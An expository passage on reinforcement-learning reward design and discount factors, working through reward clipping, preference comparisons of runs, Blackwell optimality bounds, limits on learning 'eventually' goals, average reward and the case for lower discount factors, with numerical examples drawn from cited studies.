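A common mistake is to reward progress without taking the reward back when the agent retreats. Suppose the robot in the dry corridor gets 1 for each step towards the door, 0 for each step away and an extra 1 for reaching the door. At γ = 0.9, walking straight to the door gives a return of 4.75. Walking to position 4 and then stepping back and forth between positions 3 and 4 gives 6.55, so the best policy never reaches the door.

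Raising γ does not help with this kind of mistake. Marklund and colleagues show the same problem in a task where the designer ranks policies by long-run average reward, without using γ. Their agent has to cross a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a reward of M. It then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose M is 20, a full round takes 100 moves, and the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for being on the stepping stone. Waiting on the stone then earns 1 per move, while completing rounds earns 21 per 100 moves. By the true rewards, waiting on the stone scores −1 per move, the worst average possible in this task.

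For a large enough M and a long enough wait, mixing even a small share of each state's value into its reward provably has this effect. Potential-based shaping can also use the states' values, but it avoids the problem by subtracting each value again on the next move. The mixing can happen even when nobody deliberately adds a hint. People may choose between single moves by how promising the next state looks. A learning method that assumes they are judging only the immediate reward then learns the states' values and treats them as rewards.

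### Clipping

Reward clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, usually from −1 to 1. Mnih and colleagues used it in 2015 so that one set of learning parameters would work on many Atari games. Clipping changes the ratios between rewards, unlike multiplying them all by a constant. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but after clipping both are worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that when most rewards lie outside the range, the agent maximises how often it gets rewards instead of their sum.

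Clipping can cancel a repair that depends on a large bonus. In the task with a distraction of 0.01 and a larger reward 100 steps away, the larger reward must be about 377 for the agent to pursue it at γ = 0.9. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, and the agent chooses the distraction again. Clipping can also remove a reversal by chance. In the corridor with rising costs, it turns the costs of 1 to 5 into a constant cost of 1, and the robot walks to the door at any γ between 0 and 1.

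Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a clipped DQN agent with one that used unclipped rewards and Pop-Art on 57 Atari games. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 of them. Its median advantage was only 0.4 per cent, but its mean advantage was 34 per cent because it scored far higher on a few games. The agents also differed in their normalisation, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the relative sizes of the rewards mattered. There is more direct evidence in Ms. Pac-Man, where the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

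Preserving the true ratios between rewards did not always help. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to γ = 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds. With such a short horizon, learning from clipped rewards led to a higher game score than learning from the actual points.

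The experiment also shows why researchers clip rewards. Without clipping or Pop-Art, gradient sizes differed too much for a single step size to suit all the games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each game. Across 95 per cent of the games, it varied by a factor of more than a million without either method, almost ten thousand with clipping and less than a hundred with Pop-Art.

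### Comparing whole runs

Most repairs change the ratios between rewards, so a designer needs a way to check the new rewards before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose taking two complete runs, deciding which one people would prefer, and adding up the rewards of each. If the run people like less scores higher, the rewards are wrong. The pit example fails this test because jumping in totals −7, while reaching the goal totals −10.

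"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examines ten in detail. For nine of the ten, it was possible to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

The other two did rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each reward function would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

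score of staying parked = p × score of a success + (1−p) × score of a crash.

If a parked car scores 0, a success 10 and a crash −90, then p is 0.9, and driving scores as well as parking even if the car crashes after every nine successful trips. If each trip is one kilometre and crashes happen halfway through, that is one crash every 9.5 kilometres. For the rewards to favour driving only when the car averages more than 100,000 kilometres per crash, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

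None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, according to Knox and colleagues' rough estimate from accident statistics. The strictest would still have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which they say this standard should not apply.)

One objection to a very large crash penalty is that it might teach an untrained agent to stay parked forever. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to full size as the driving improves. The full penalty would still define the task, and the smaller one would be a temporary aid to learning.

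Hints were common in the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Thirteen clearly rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, in addition to results. Eight of these were among the ten publications examined closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints preserved the best policy. For eight publications, the researchers described how they had chosen their rewards, and in every case they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Rewards tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning.

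Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use comparisons between runs to choose the rewards in the first place. The designer lists measurable outcomes, such as the length of a trip and its cost, and the method finds a weight for each one. To do this, it generates pairs of runs, and a person picks the better run in each pair. In the pit example, a preference for the goal would mean that the goal reward and the pit penalty together must exceed 18 step costs. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the method selects the next pair so that the answer will rule out about half of the rest. The method only has to find the proportions between the weights, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which run is better. However, a mistaken answer could permanently rule out the right weights.

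Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, and Shi and Knox score runs by their overall outcomes, so neither comparison detects a reversal caused by γ. The corridor with rising costs passes the test without discounting but fails it at γ = 0.9. A designer who trains with a discount therefore has to repeat the comparison using the same γ.

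## How close to one must the discount factor be, and can it be dropped?

In the corridor with rising costs, the robot stays at the wall when γ = 0.9 but walks to the door when γ is 0.95 or higher. Every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. A designer who knew the threshold could set γ above it. But the values proven to be high enough are often extremely close to one, and no single value is high enough for every environment.

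### Where the best policy stops changing

David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite task has at least one policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to one. Such a policy is called "Blackwell optimal". *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why one always exists. A policy's values solve a finite set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points, and the ranking of the two policies can change only at those points. Since there are finitely many policies, their ranking stays fixed once γ is close enough to one.

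In the corridor with rising costs, the crossing at γ ≈ 0.916 is the only solution of 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = 5γ⁴ between 0 and 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once among three options:

- Option A gives a reward of 1 on the first move.
- Option B gives 6 on the second move and −8 on the third, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
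- Option C gives 8/3 on the second move and −16/9 on the third, and is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Option A is best when γ is below 1/4, B is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is best again above 1/2. At exactly 3/4, C ties with A because both are worth 1, so an algorithm that uses γ = 3/4 may return C. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, even though A is optimal from 1/2 onwards.

As γ rises, Option A goes from better to worse and then back to better. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, given enough states, the better of two policies can switch at every discount factor in any list. A designer who sees a robot reach its goal at γ = 0.8 and 0.9 therefore can't conclude that it will also do so at 0.95.

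A Blackwell optimal policy may not reach the goal either. If the goal gives a reward only once and a distraction gives one forever, the policy stays with the distraction. But when the only reward is a bonus for arriving at the goal, a policy's value approaches its probability of arriving as γ approaches one. A Blackwell optimal policy then has the highest probability of arriving and, among policies with that probability, the shortest average time over the runs that arrive. Teichteil-Königsbuch's two criteria rank policies in the same order when every move has the same cost. With step costs and no traps, a Blackwell optimal policy has the lowest average total cost.

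### How near to one is near enough?

To bound the Blackwell discount factor, Grand-Clément and Petrik use a fact about polynomials with whole-number coefficients: two different roots can't be arbitrarily close together. The crossing points of two policies are roots of such a polynomial, and so is γ = 1. The last crossing must therefore lie some minimum distance below one. For a task with n states, in which all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 1/m, they prove that the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

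η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ.

Here r is m times the size of the largest reward. The bound holds however the states are connected, but η is tiny even for small tasks.

Later work has improved the bound a great deal. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) tightened it and extended it to two-player games. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bound further. It also corrected a method used in the earlier work, which relied on a published theorem that lacked a necessary condition.

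The main improvement comes from comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, the Blackwell discount factor is at most 1/(1+ρ), where

ρ = 1 / (4W · mⁿ⁻¹ · K)

and K is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects, rounding the half down. For the corridor with rising costs, which has six states and a largest cost of 5, the two bounds compare as follows. In the slippery version, each step right succeeds with probability 0.8, so m = 5.

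| Largest safe distance of γ from one | Reliable moves | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸ |
| Bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.0014 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exact threshold | 0.084 | 0.068 |

Double precision, the common 64-bit number format, can't represent the first row's discount factors. The largest number below one in that format is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so they would round to exactly one. The newer bound is usable for the reliable corridor but requires a horizon of about two million moves on the slippery floor, where 15 would be enough.

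Some tasks do need a γ that close to one. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent starts at the bottom of a chain and can either wait there for zero reward or try to climb. Each step up succeeds with probability 1/m, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per move forever. With 21 states, m = 2 and a reward of −1 for each attempt, the agent needs 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million, to reach the top. Climbing is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least about that long, so for any γ below about 0.999999 the best discounted policy is to stay at the bottom. This example matches the factor mⁿ⁻¹ in the bound exactly, which leaves only the factor K in doubt.

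Even with reliable moves, the discount factor may have to be very close to one. For infinitely many values of n, Allamigeon and colleagues find tasks with n states and reliable moves in which the discount factor's required distance from one is smaller than exp(−c(n ln n)^(1/3))/W, for some fixed c. This bound shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

A designer who only wants the robot to arrive can ask for less. Suppose that every move costs at least c and at most C, and that from every state some policy reaches the goal in H moves or fewer on average. Going to the goal then costs at most CH, while never arriving costs at least c/(1−γ). The best discounted policy is therefore certain to arrive if

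1/(1−γ) > (C/c) · H.

A policy that might miss the goal would have to enter some state from which it never reaches the goal, and its total cost from that state would be higher than the cost of going to the goal. In the reliable corridor, C/c is 5 and H is 5, so any γ above 0.96 is enough. On the slippery floor, H is 6.25 and the limit is 0.968. Both limits are much closer to the exact thresholds than the general bounds are, but to calculate them the designer has to know how long it takes to reach the goal.

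### Can a designer choose γ without knowing the environment?

That time depends on the environment's probabilities, which an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know at the start. Suppose the agent can take a quick route, which reaches the goal on the first move with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap. Alternatively, it can use its first move to enter a waiting room, from which each later move takes it to the goal with probability q. Waiting always succeeds in the end. With an arrival bonus of 1, the waiting room is worth

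qγ / (1 − γ(1−q)).

If q equals 1−γ, this simplifies to γ/(1+γ), which is less than one half for every γ below one. At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, waiting is worth 0.497 and the agent gambles on the quick route. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the value of waiting to 0.909, so the agent waits. But q may be 0.001 in another environment, where waiting is again worth slightly less than 0.5 at γ = 0.999.

Changing the rewards doesn't solve this problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a task with four states. Whatever rewards and γ a designer chooses, knowing the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, there are some probabilities for which an optimal discounted policy doesn't have the highest chance of reaching the goal. This is true even if the rewards can depend on the whole run so far. In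 the proof, the rewards must favour going straight to the goal over staying away for ever. But after some number of moves, discounting makes all remaining rewards too small to matter, so a route that reaches the goal only after that point scores almost the same as one that never does.

This is compatible with every finite environment having a Blackwell discount factor, because the factor depends on the environment and no single γ is high enough for all of them. The bounds in the table assume that every probability is a multiple of 1/m for a known m, so nonzero probabilities can't be arbitrarily small. Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound is possible without such an assumption.

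### What a learner cannot guarantee about "eventually"

Giving the agent the goal itself instead of rewards might avoid the problem. The goal can be written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for describing runs, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The agent then tries to maximise the probability that the run satisfies a formula such as "eventually reach the goal".

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this objective has its own limitation. They ask for a PAC guarantee on the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula, with ε and δ as before. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. They show that an algorithm with such a guarantee exists for a formula if and only if a fixed number of moves is enough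 to decide whether a run satisfies it. So no algorithm can give this guarantee for "eventually reach the goal", although one can for "reach the goal within 100 moves".

Two small environments show why. In each, the agent has two actions, and either one leaves the starting state with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to a dead end. In the second, the two are swapped. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be right with probability 1−δ, it needs at least

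ln(2δ) / ln(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p. The result holds even if the agent can try any action in any state without having to travel there. Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result for goals of reaching a state and of staying safe.

Discounted objectives do have PAC guarantees, because missing a reward that would arrive very late loses little discounted value. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, the right action is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0. An algorithm with ε = 0.001 may therefore return either, although by the designer's measure the right action always reaches the goal and the wrong one never does.

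An agent can still learn such a goal despite the theorem. If it keeps trying both actions, it will eventually leave the starting state and find out which action is right, but it can't know in advance how long this will take. Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention one earlier algorithm that must be given the smallest probability of any possible transition, and another that must be given the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state. A deadline also restores the guarantee, but it changes the goal.

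They also tested several existing algorithms for temporal-logic goals. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-action example, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a nearly optimal policy in 90 per cent of runs. Many of these algorithms turn the formula into rewards and add settings such as a discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the policies optimal for those rewards match the original goal only in a limit that the settings never reach.

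### Setting γ to one when the run ends at the goal

If the run ends at the goal, the designer can leave out the discount altogether. Planners call a task with uncertain moves, a terminal goal and undiscounted costs a *stochastic shortest-path problem*. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave two standard conditions for such problems in 1991:

- At least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
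- Every policy that doesn't do so has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

Under these conditions, Bellman's equation has exactly one solution, his method of repeated sweeps converges to it, and the resulting policy is certain to reach the goal. The second condition holds if every move has a positive cost. A trap breaks the first condition because no policy can reach the goal from inside it.

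The corridor with rising costs satisfies both conditions. Suppose the robot starts with cost estimates of zero and learns at γ = 1. Each push against the wall costs 1 and raises the estimated cost of pushing by 1. Once that estimate exceeds 15, walking has the lower estimated cost, and the robot goes to the door. At γ = 0.9, the estimate for pushing stops rising before it reaches the cost of walking, so the robot keeps pushing.

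Dropping the discount can slow down computation, because the number of sweeps can then depend on how small the penalty for wasting time is. In the same example, Bellman's method needs 15 sweeps, because the estimate at position 0 rises by 1 per sweep until it reaches 15. If the penalty for pushing against the wall were only 0.01, the method would need 1,500 sweeps.

An arrival bonus without step penalties breaks the second condition, since never arriving carries no penalty. In the dry corridor at γ = 1, every position has a value of 1, because the robot can still reach the door from there. At position 0, pushing left against the wall therefore ties with stepping right to position 1. A robot that settles ties in favour of "left" pushes against the wall forever and never collects the reward of 1, although it could still reach the door at any time.

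With γ = 1, Bellman's equation also no longer has a unique solution. If every initial guess is 2, each position keeps the value 2 because its neighbour has that value, and the values stay wrong however many sweeps are run. A robot that chooses randomly between tied actions reaches the door, but takes 30 moves on average instead of five. A small penalty for each step or a γ slightly below one removes the ties.

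### Average reward per move

For tasks that go on for ever, the usual alternative to discounting is the average reward per move. Suppose an office robot can go round one of two loops. The printer loop takes five moves and gives a reward of 5 at the end, and the mail loop takes ten moves and gives 20. The averages are 1 and 2 per move, so the mail loop is better. With discounting, the loops are worth

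printer: 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

mail: 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰).

The mail loop has the higher value only if 3γ⁵ > 1, which means γ must be above 0.803. Below that, the robot takes the printer loop and collects half as much reward in the long run.

Average reward can also express a goal exactly. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on every move after it first reaches the goal and 0 before that, a policy's long-run average equals its probability of ever reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues use this encoding to prove that the policy with the highest average reward has the highest chance of reaching the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are, which no discounted reward fixed in advance can guarantee.

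But the average ignores delay, so a robot that wanders for a million moves before it arrives has the same average as one that goes directly. The average can also jump when the policy changes only slightly. If a robot in the dry corridor steps right with probability x on each move and left otherwise, its average is 1 for every x above 0 and 0 at x = 0. Such an average gives no guidance to a learning method that improves the policy in small steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik write that most recent algorithms for average reward need assumptions about how the states are connected, and that some of these assumptions are hard to verify even when the environment is fully known.

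Speed does count when the robot returns to the start after each arrival, as in the task where Georgiev and colleagues put two limits on the bonus B. Those limits, the subject of their Proposition 4, come from comparing average costs per move. Let the cheapest route cost L* and take n* moves, including the return to the start, and let another route cost L and take n moves. The cheapest route is at least as good if

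(L* − B)/n* ≤ (L − B)/n.

Multiplying out gives B(n* − n) ≤ n*L − nL*, which leads to a different limit for each kind of competitor:

| Alternative to the cheapest route | Condition on the bonus |
|---|---|
| A faster route (n < n*) | B ≤ (n*L − nL*)/(n* − n) |
| A slower route (n > n*) | B ≥ (nL* − n*L)/(n − n*) |
| A loop that avoids the goal, at an average cost of c per move | B ≥ L* − n*c |

In the earlier example, where the cheapest route took ten moves and cost 10, these conditions put the bonus between 5 and 30. Adding a slower route that takes 20 moves and costs 12 raises the lower limit to 8. With a bonus of 6, the robot takes the slower route, because its net cost is spread over 20 moves and averages 0.3 per move, compared with 0.4 for the cheapest route.

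The range is never empty, because B = L* always satisfies all three conditions. The route with the smallest total penalty then has a net average of zero, and no other route or loop can do better. But setting B = L* requires knowing L*, and a designer who knows it has already solved much of the problem.

The formula printed in the proposition does not follow from the inequality. It depends only on ratios of lengths and ratios of costs, so its limits would stay the same if every cost doubled, when they should double too. In the example, it would cap the bonus at 0.375 instead of 30, which would leave no acceptable bonus.

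### True costs or a discount below one?

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that robots should minimise their true costs and stop at the goal. They tested this by running Q-learning without a discount on mazes with reliable moves. On one representative maze, with 90 per cent of actions chosen for exploration, Q-learning found the correct cost for every state in all 100 runs, taking about 0.6 seconds on average. An agent that first explored the whole maze and then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, was about 250 times as fast.

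Undiscounted Q-learning had more trouble when moves were uncertain. When each action had its intended effect with probability 0.999, it still found the correct costs if it explored enough. At 0.99 it did not, even with 10,000 episodes instead of 3,000. A high learning rate can also keep noisy estimates from settling, so the missing discount may not be the cause. The mazes were small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every state and action, so the results provide little evidence about neural networks.

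The reason to keep γ below one is that learning takes more effort as γ approaches one. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a method for known environments whose number of iterations grows roughly with 1/(1−γ), and methods for unknown environments whose number of samples grows roughly with 1/(1−γ)³. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the iterations by about ten and the samples by about a thousand. Tessler and Mannor also found that training their simulated hopping robot became unstable when γ was above 0.99.

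A high γ causes less difficulty for a planner that knows the environment. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming can solve the discounted problem in a time that grows with the number of digits needed to write γ, not with the horizon. Even with their extreme discount factors, the running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the problem, although the arithmetic needs far more digits than usual. The older exact algorithms for Blackwell optimal policies are so intricate that they knew of no public implementation.

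The two sides often want the same policy. In a finite task with step costs and no traps, any γ above the Blackwell discount factor gives a policy with the lowest true cost, so a robot trained at γ = 0.95 in the corridor with rising costs does what Georgiev and colleagues want. They object that a designer can rarely tell whether γ is high enough. Alur and colleagues' theorem supports this objection for a learner in an unknown environment. But the result on "eventually" means that removing the discount doesn't give such a learner a guarantee either.

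## When does a lower discount factor serve the designer better?

In the corridor with rising penalties, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the robot go to the door. In other tasks, a higher γ gives a worse policy by the designer's own measure, partly because learning takes more effort. A higher γ also makes the agent give more weight to later rewards, which can do harm if, for example, the designer counts only the rewards from the first twelve moves.

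### Twelve moves to collect the rewards

Van Seijen and colleagues built small grid tasks in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. They measured performance by the undiscounted sum of rewards over 12 moves. They then measured the metric gap at many values of γ and found that the best γ depended on the task.

A high γ works best when the agent has to accept a small penalty now to get a large reward later. Suppose the penalty is 1 on the second move and the reward is 5 on the eighth. The discounted return is then −γ + 5γ⁷, which is positive only if γ is above about 0.76. With a lower γ, the agent avoids the penalty and forgoes the reward, although collecting both would add 4 to the designer's total.

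A low γ works best in a task with a small object nearby and a large one further off. With a high γ, the best discounted policy goes to the large object first and runs out of time before it can collect the small one. These numbers, chosen for illustration, show how that happens:

| | Small object first | Large object first |
|---|---|---|
| Small object (reward 1) | move 3 | move 15 |
| Large object (reward 5) | move 11 | move 7 |
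| Total after 12 moves | 6 | 5 |
| Discounted return at γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Discounted return at γ = 0.9 | 2.55 | 2.89 |

The discounted sum has no deadline, so a reward on move 15 still counts towards it. For every γ between about 0.72 and one, the policy with the higher discounted sum takes the large object first, so the Blackwell optimal policy is the wrong one here. Van Seijen and colleagues got a similar result without a deadline, when the criterion was the number of moves needed to collect everything. In the table, that number is 11 for one order and 15 for the other.

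In the remaining task, wind pushes the agent to the left 40 per cent of the time, whatever it does. The agent can go past a negative object and risk being blown into it, or make a detour. A γ in the middle of the range is best. Suppose there are three routes to a reward of 1:

- The direct route takes five moves and succeeds with probability 0.6.
- A short detour takes nine moves and succeeds with probability 0.9.
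- A long detour takes fifteen moves and always succeeds.

With a deadline of 12 moves, the designer wants the agent to take the short detour. The best discounted policy does so only if γ is between about 0.904 and 0.983. If γ is lower, the policy takes the direct route to save time. If γ is higher, it takes the long detour and arrives too late.

No γ closes the metric gap completely in the windy task. An agent with only a few moves left should risk the direct route, because it has no time for a detour, but the best discounted policy doesn't depend on how much time remains.

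### Planning from a small sample

Now suppose the designer does care about the distant future and judges policies at γₑ = 0.99, but the planner has to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. It then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that planning with a γ below 0.99 can then give a policy that scores higher at γₑ = 0.99 than the policy found by planning with γ = 0.99.

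A lower discount factor γ can serve the designer better when the planner estimates transitions from a sample, because it reduces overfitting, the planner's tendency to adapt its policy to accidents of the sample. With a high γ, the choice of action depends on long chains of estimated transitions, each of which may be wrong. With γ = 0 and known rewards, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions can't affect its choice.

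Jiang and colleagues make this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided that each state has a single action with the highest reward. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. They prove this by slowing the environment down. For example, if the agent stays where it is with an added probability of 91 per cent on each move, policies rank at γ = 0.99 exactly as they did in the original environment at γ = 0.9. When γ is close enough to one, the set contains at least 1/A² of all policies, where A is the number of actions, unless the highest reward is available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

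The count enters a bound on the planning loss, the value at γₑ that the designer loses by using the planner's policy instead of the best one. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss in every state is at most

Rₘₐₓ(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ)²) · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n)).

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward, S is the number of states and Π is the number of policies in the set. Rewards must not be negative. The first term is the bias from using a lower γ. It equals Rₘₐₓ times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ), and falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second term bounds the estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks as the planner gets more data.

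The bound explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is too loose for choosing one. For ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, with Π set to all 1,024 policies, it gives:

| Samples of each action in each state | γ with the lowest bound | Loss guaranteed to be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.898 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9898 | 51 |

No policy in this task can have a value above 100, so the guarantee is almost useless until the sample is enormous. Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, giving the planner 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten moves each. The best γ for planning could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data. In a related test with known rewards, raising γ always improved the policy's score in the estimated environment, but its score in the true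 environment first improved and then got worse.

### Tetris with a shorter horizon

Errors can also come from the function approximator. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) reports an example from Tetris, a video game in which the player drops pieces onto a board and scores by completing lines. The natural discount factor is 1, because a line is worth the same whenever the player completes it. Petrik and Scherrer used approximate value iteration, a version of Bellman's method that fits a formula to the values after each sweep. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, the resulting player completed a little over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 with γ = 1.

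Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain this with standard error bounds. Their total bound adds the same bias term as Jiang and colleagues' to a bound on the approximation error, which grows with 1/(1−γ)³ under a plausible assumption. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and each sweep makes an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible value, the total bound is lowest at a discount factor of about 0.77. But they prove that this bound overestimates the error when γ is close to one, since the actual loss can't grow faster than 1/(1−γ).

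Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse, while the formula's errors enter at every step. The board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so a player completes a line at most once every 2.5 pieces on average. A lower γ may therefore remove more error than useful reward.

Rewards in Tetris are much less sparse than in a corridor with one door. At γ = 0.84 the effective horizon is about six pieces, which is long enough to complete two lines. On the chain of fifty states, where the reward could be dozens of moves away, agents with shared weights failed at a low γ. The Tetris result also concerns a weak method. Lowering γ made its poor value estimates more useful, but better methods were available. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer note that algorithms based almost entirely on approximating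 values had done poorly at the game. Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) report that another algorithm beat the existing dynamic-programming methods by a large margin.

### A penalty on large values

Lowering γ resembles regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to a learning objective so that the result depends less on accidents of the data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for some algorithms the two are exactly the same. One of these algorithms is TD(0), which estimates the value V of each state under a fixed policy by moving it towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Running TD(0) with a γ below γₑ produces the same sequence of estimates as running it with γₑ and an added penalty of

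λV², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ),

if the designer also multiplies the rewards by γₑ/γ and the step size by γ/γₑ. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05 and the rewards grow by 10 per cent.

A lower γ acts like a penalty that pulls every value estimate towards zero, so a state that looks valuable only by chance has less influence. The penalty applies each time the algorithm updates a state, so it hardly affects states that are rare in the data. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data cover the states evenly. In their experiments on 4×4 grids with random rewards and transitions, lowering γ did help more when the data were close to uniform. It also helped more when there were few recorded runs and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. A standard penalty on the squared weights brought similar gains. When the agent also had to improve its policy,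 combining that penalty with a lower γ worked better than either alone.

The equivalence also means that a designer can't avoid the bias by keeping γ at 0.99 and adding the penalty λV². The penalty shrinks large values whether they are large by accident or because the goal is near.

### When the bias is the whole value of the goal

In a goal-reaching task, the bias term can be larger than the most the agent can earn. Suppose the goal gives a single reward of 1 on the fiftieth move, and the designer judges policies at γₑ = 0.99. Reaching the goal is worth 0.61. If the planner uses γ = 0.9, the first term of Jiang and colleagues' bound is 100 − 10 = 90, so the bound does not rule out a policy that never goes to the goal. The first term falls below 0.61 only when γ is above 0.9899, so the designer can barely lower it from 0.99.

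With a staying reward, an agent that walks 50 steps and then collects 1 on every move has a value of 60.5. This is closer to the bound of 90 but still below it, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of that value. Much of it can in fact be lost. If the agent can collect a distracting reward of 0.01 per move at the start, as in Denis's task, the best policy at γ = 0.9 stays there even if the planner knows the environment perfectly. Judged at γ = 0.99, that policy has a value of 1, so the designer loses 59.5 out of 60.5.

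Jiang and colleagues' experiments don't test this danger, because their random tasks gave rewards in every state, so a planner with a short horizon could usually find a worthwhile reward nearby. The loss from a short horizon depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the planner's model is accurate. When the goal is distant and data is limited, the designer has to choose between a high γ, which lets estimation errors spoil the plan, and a low γ, which leaves the goal out of the plan.

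### Praise from human trainers

More data would not have helped the agents in experiments where people supplied the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes agents whose trainers watched them and pressed one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1). The agent learned to predict the trainer's response to each action and used the predictions as its rewards.

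People who train agents this way tend to give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone looked at 46 trainers from earlier experiments and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris had mostly praised them.

If a trainer praises an agent generously and the episode ends at the goal, the agent can earn more praise by never reaching it. Suppose the agent is one move from a goal that gives a reward of 1, but it can also walk in a circle and earn an average of 0.2 per step. Circling forever is worth 0.2/(1−γ), which is more than 1 when γ exceeds 0.8 and reaches 20 at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the rewards for its next action, so it reaches the goal if the trainer praises the right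 move more than any other in each state along the way.

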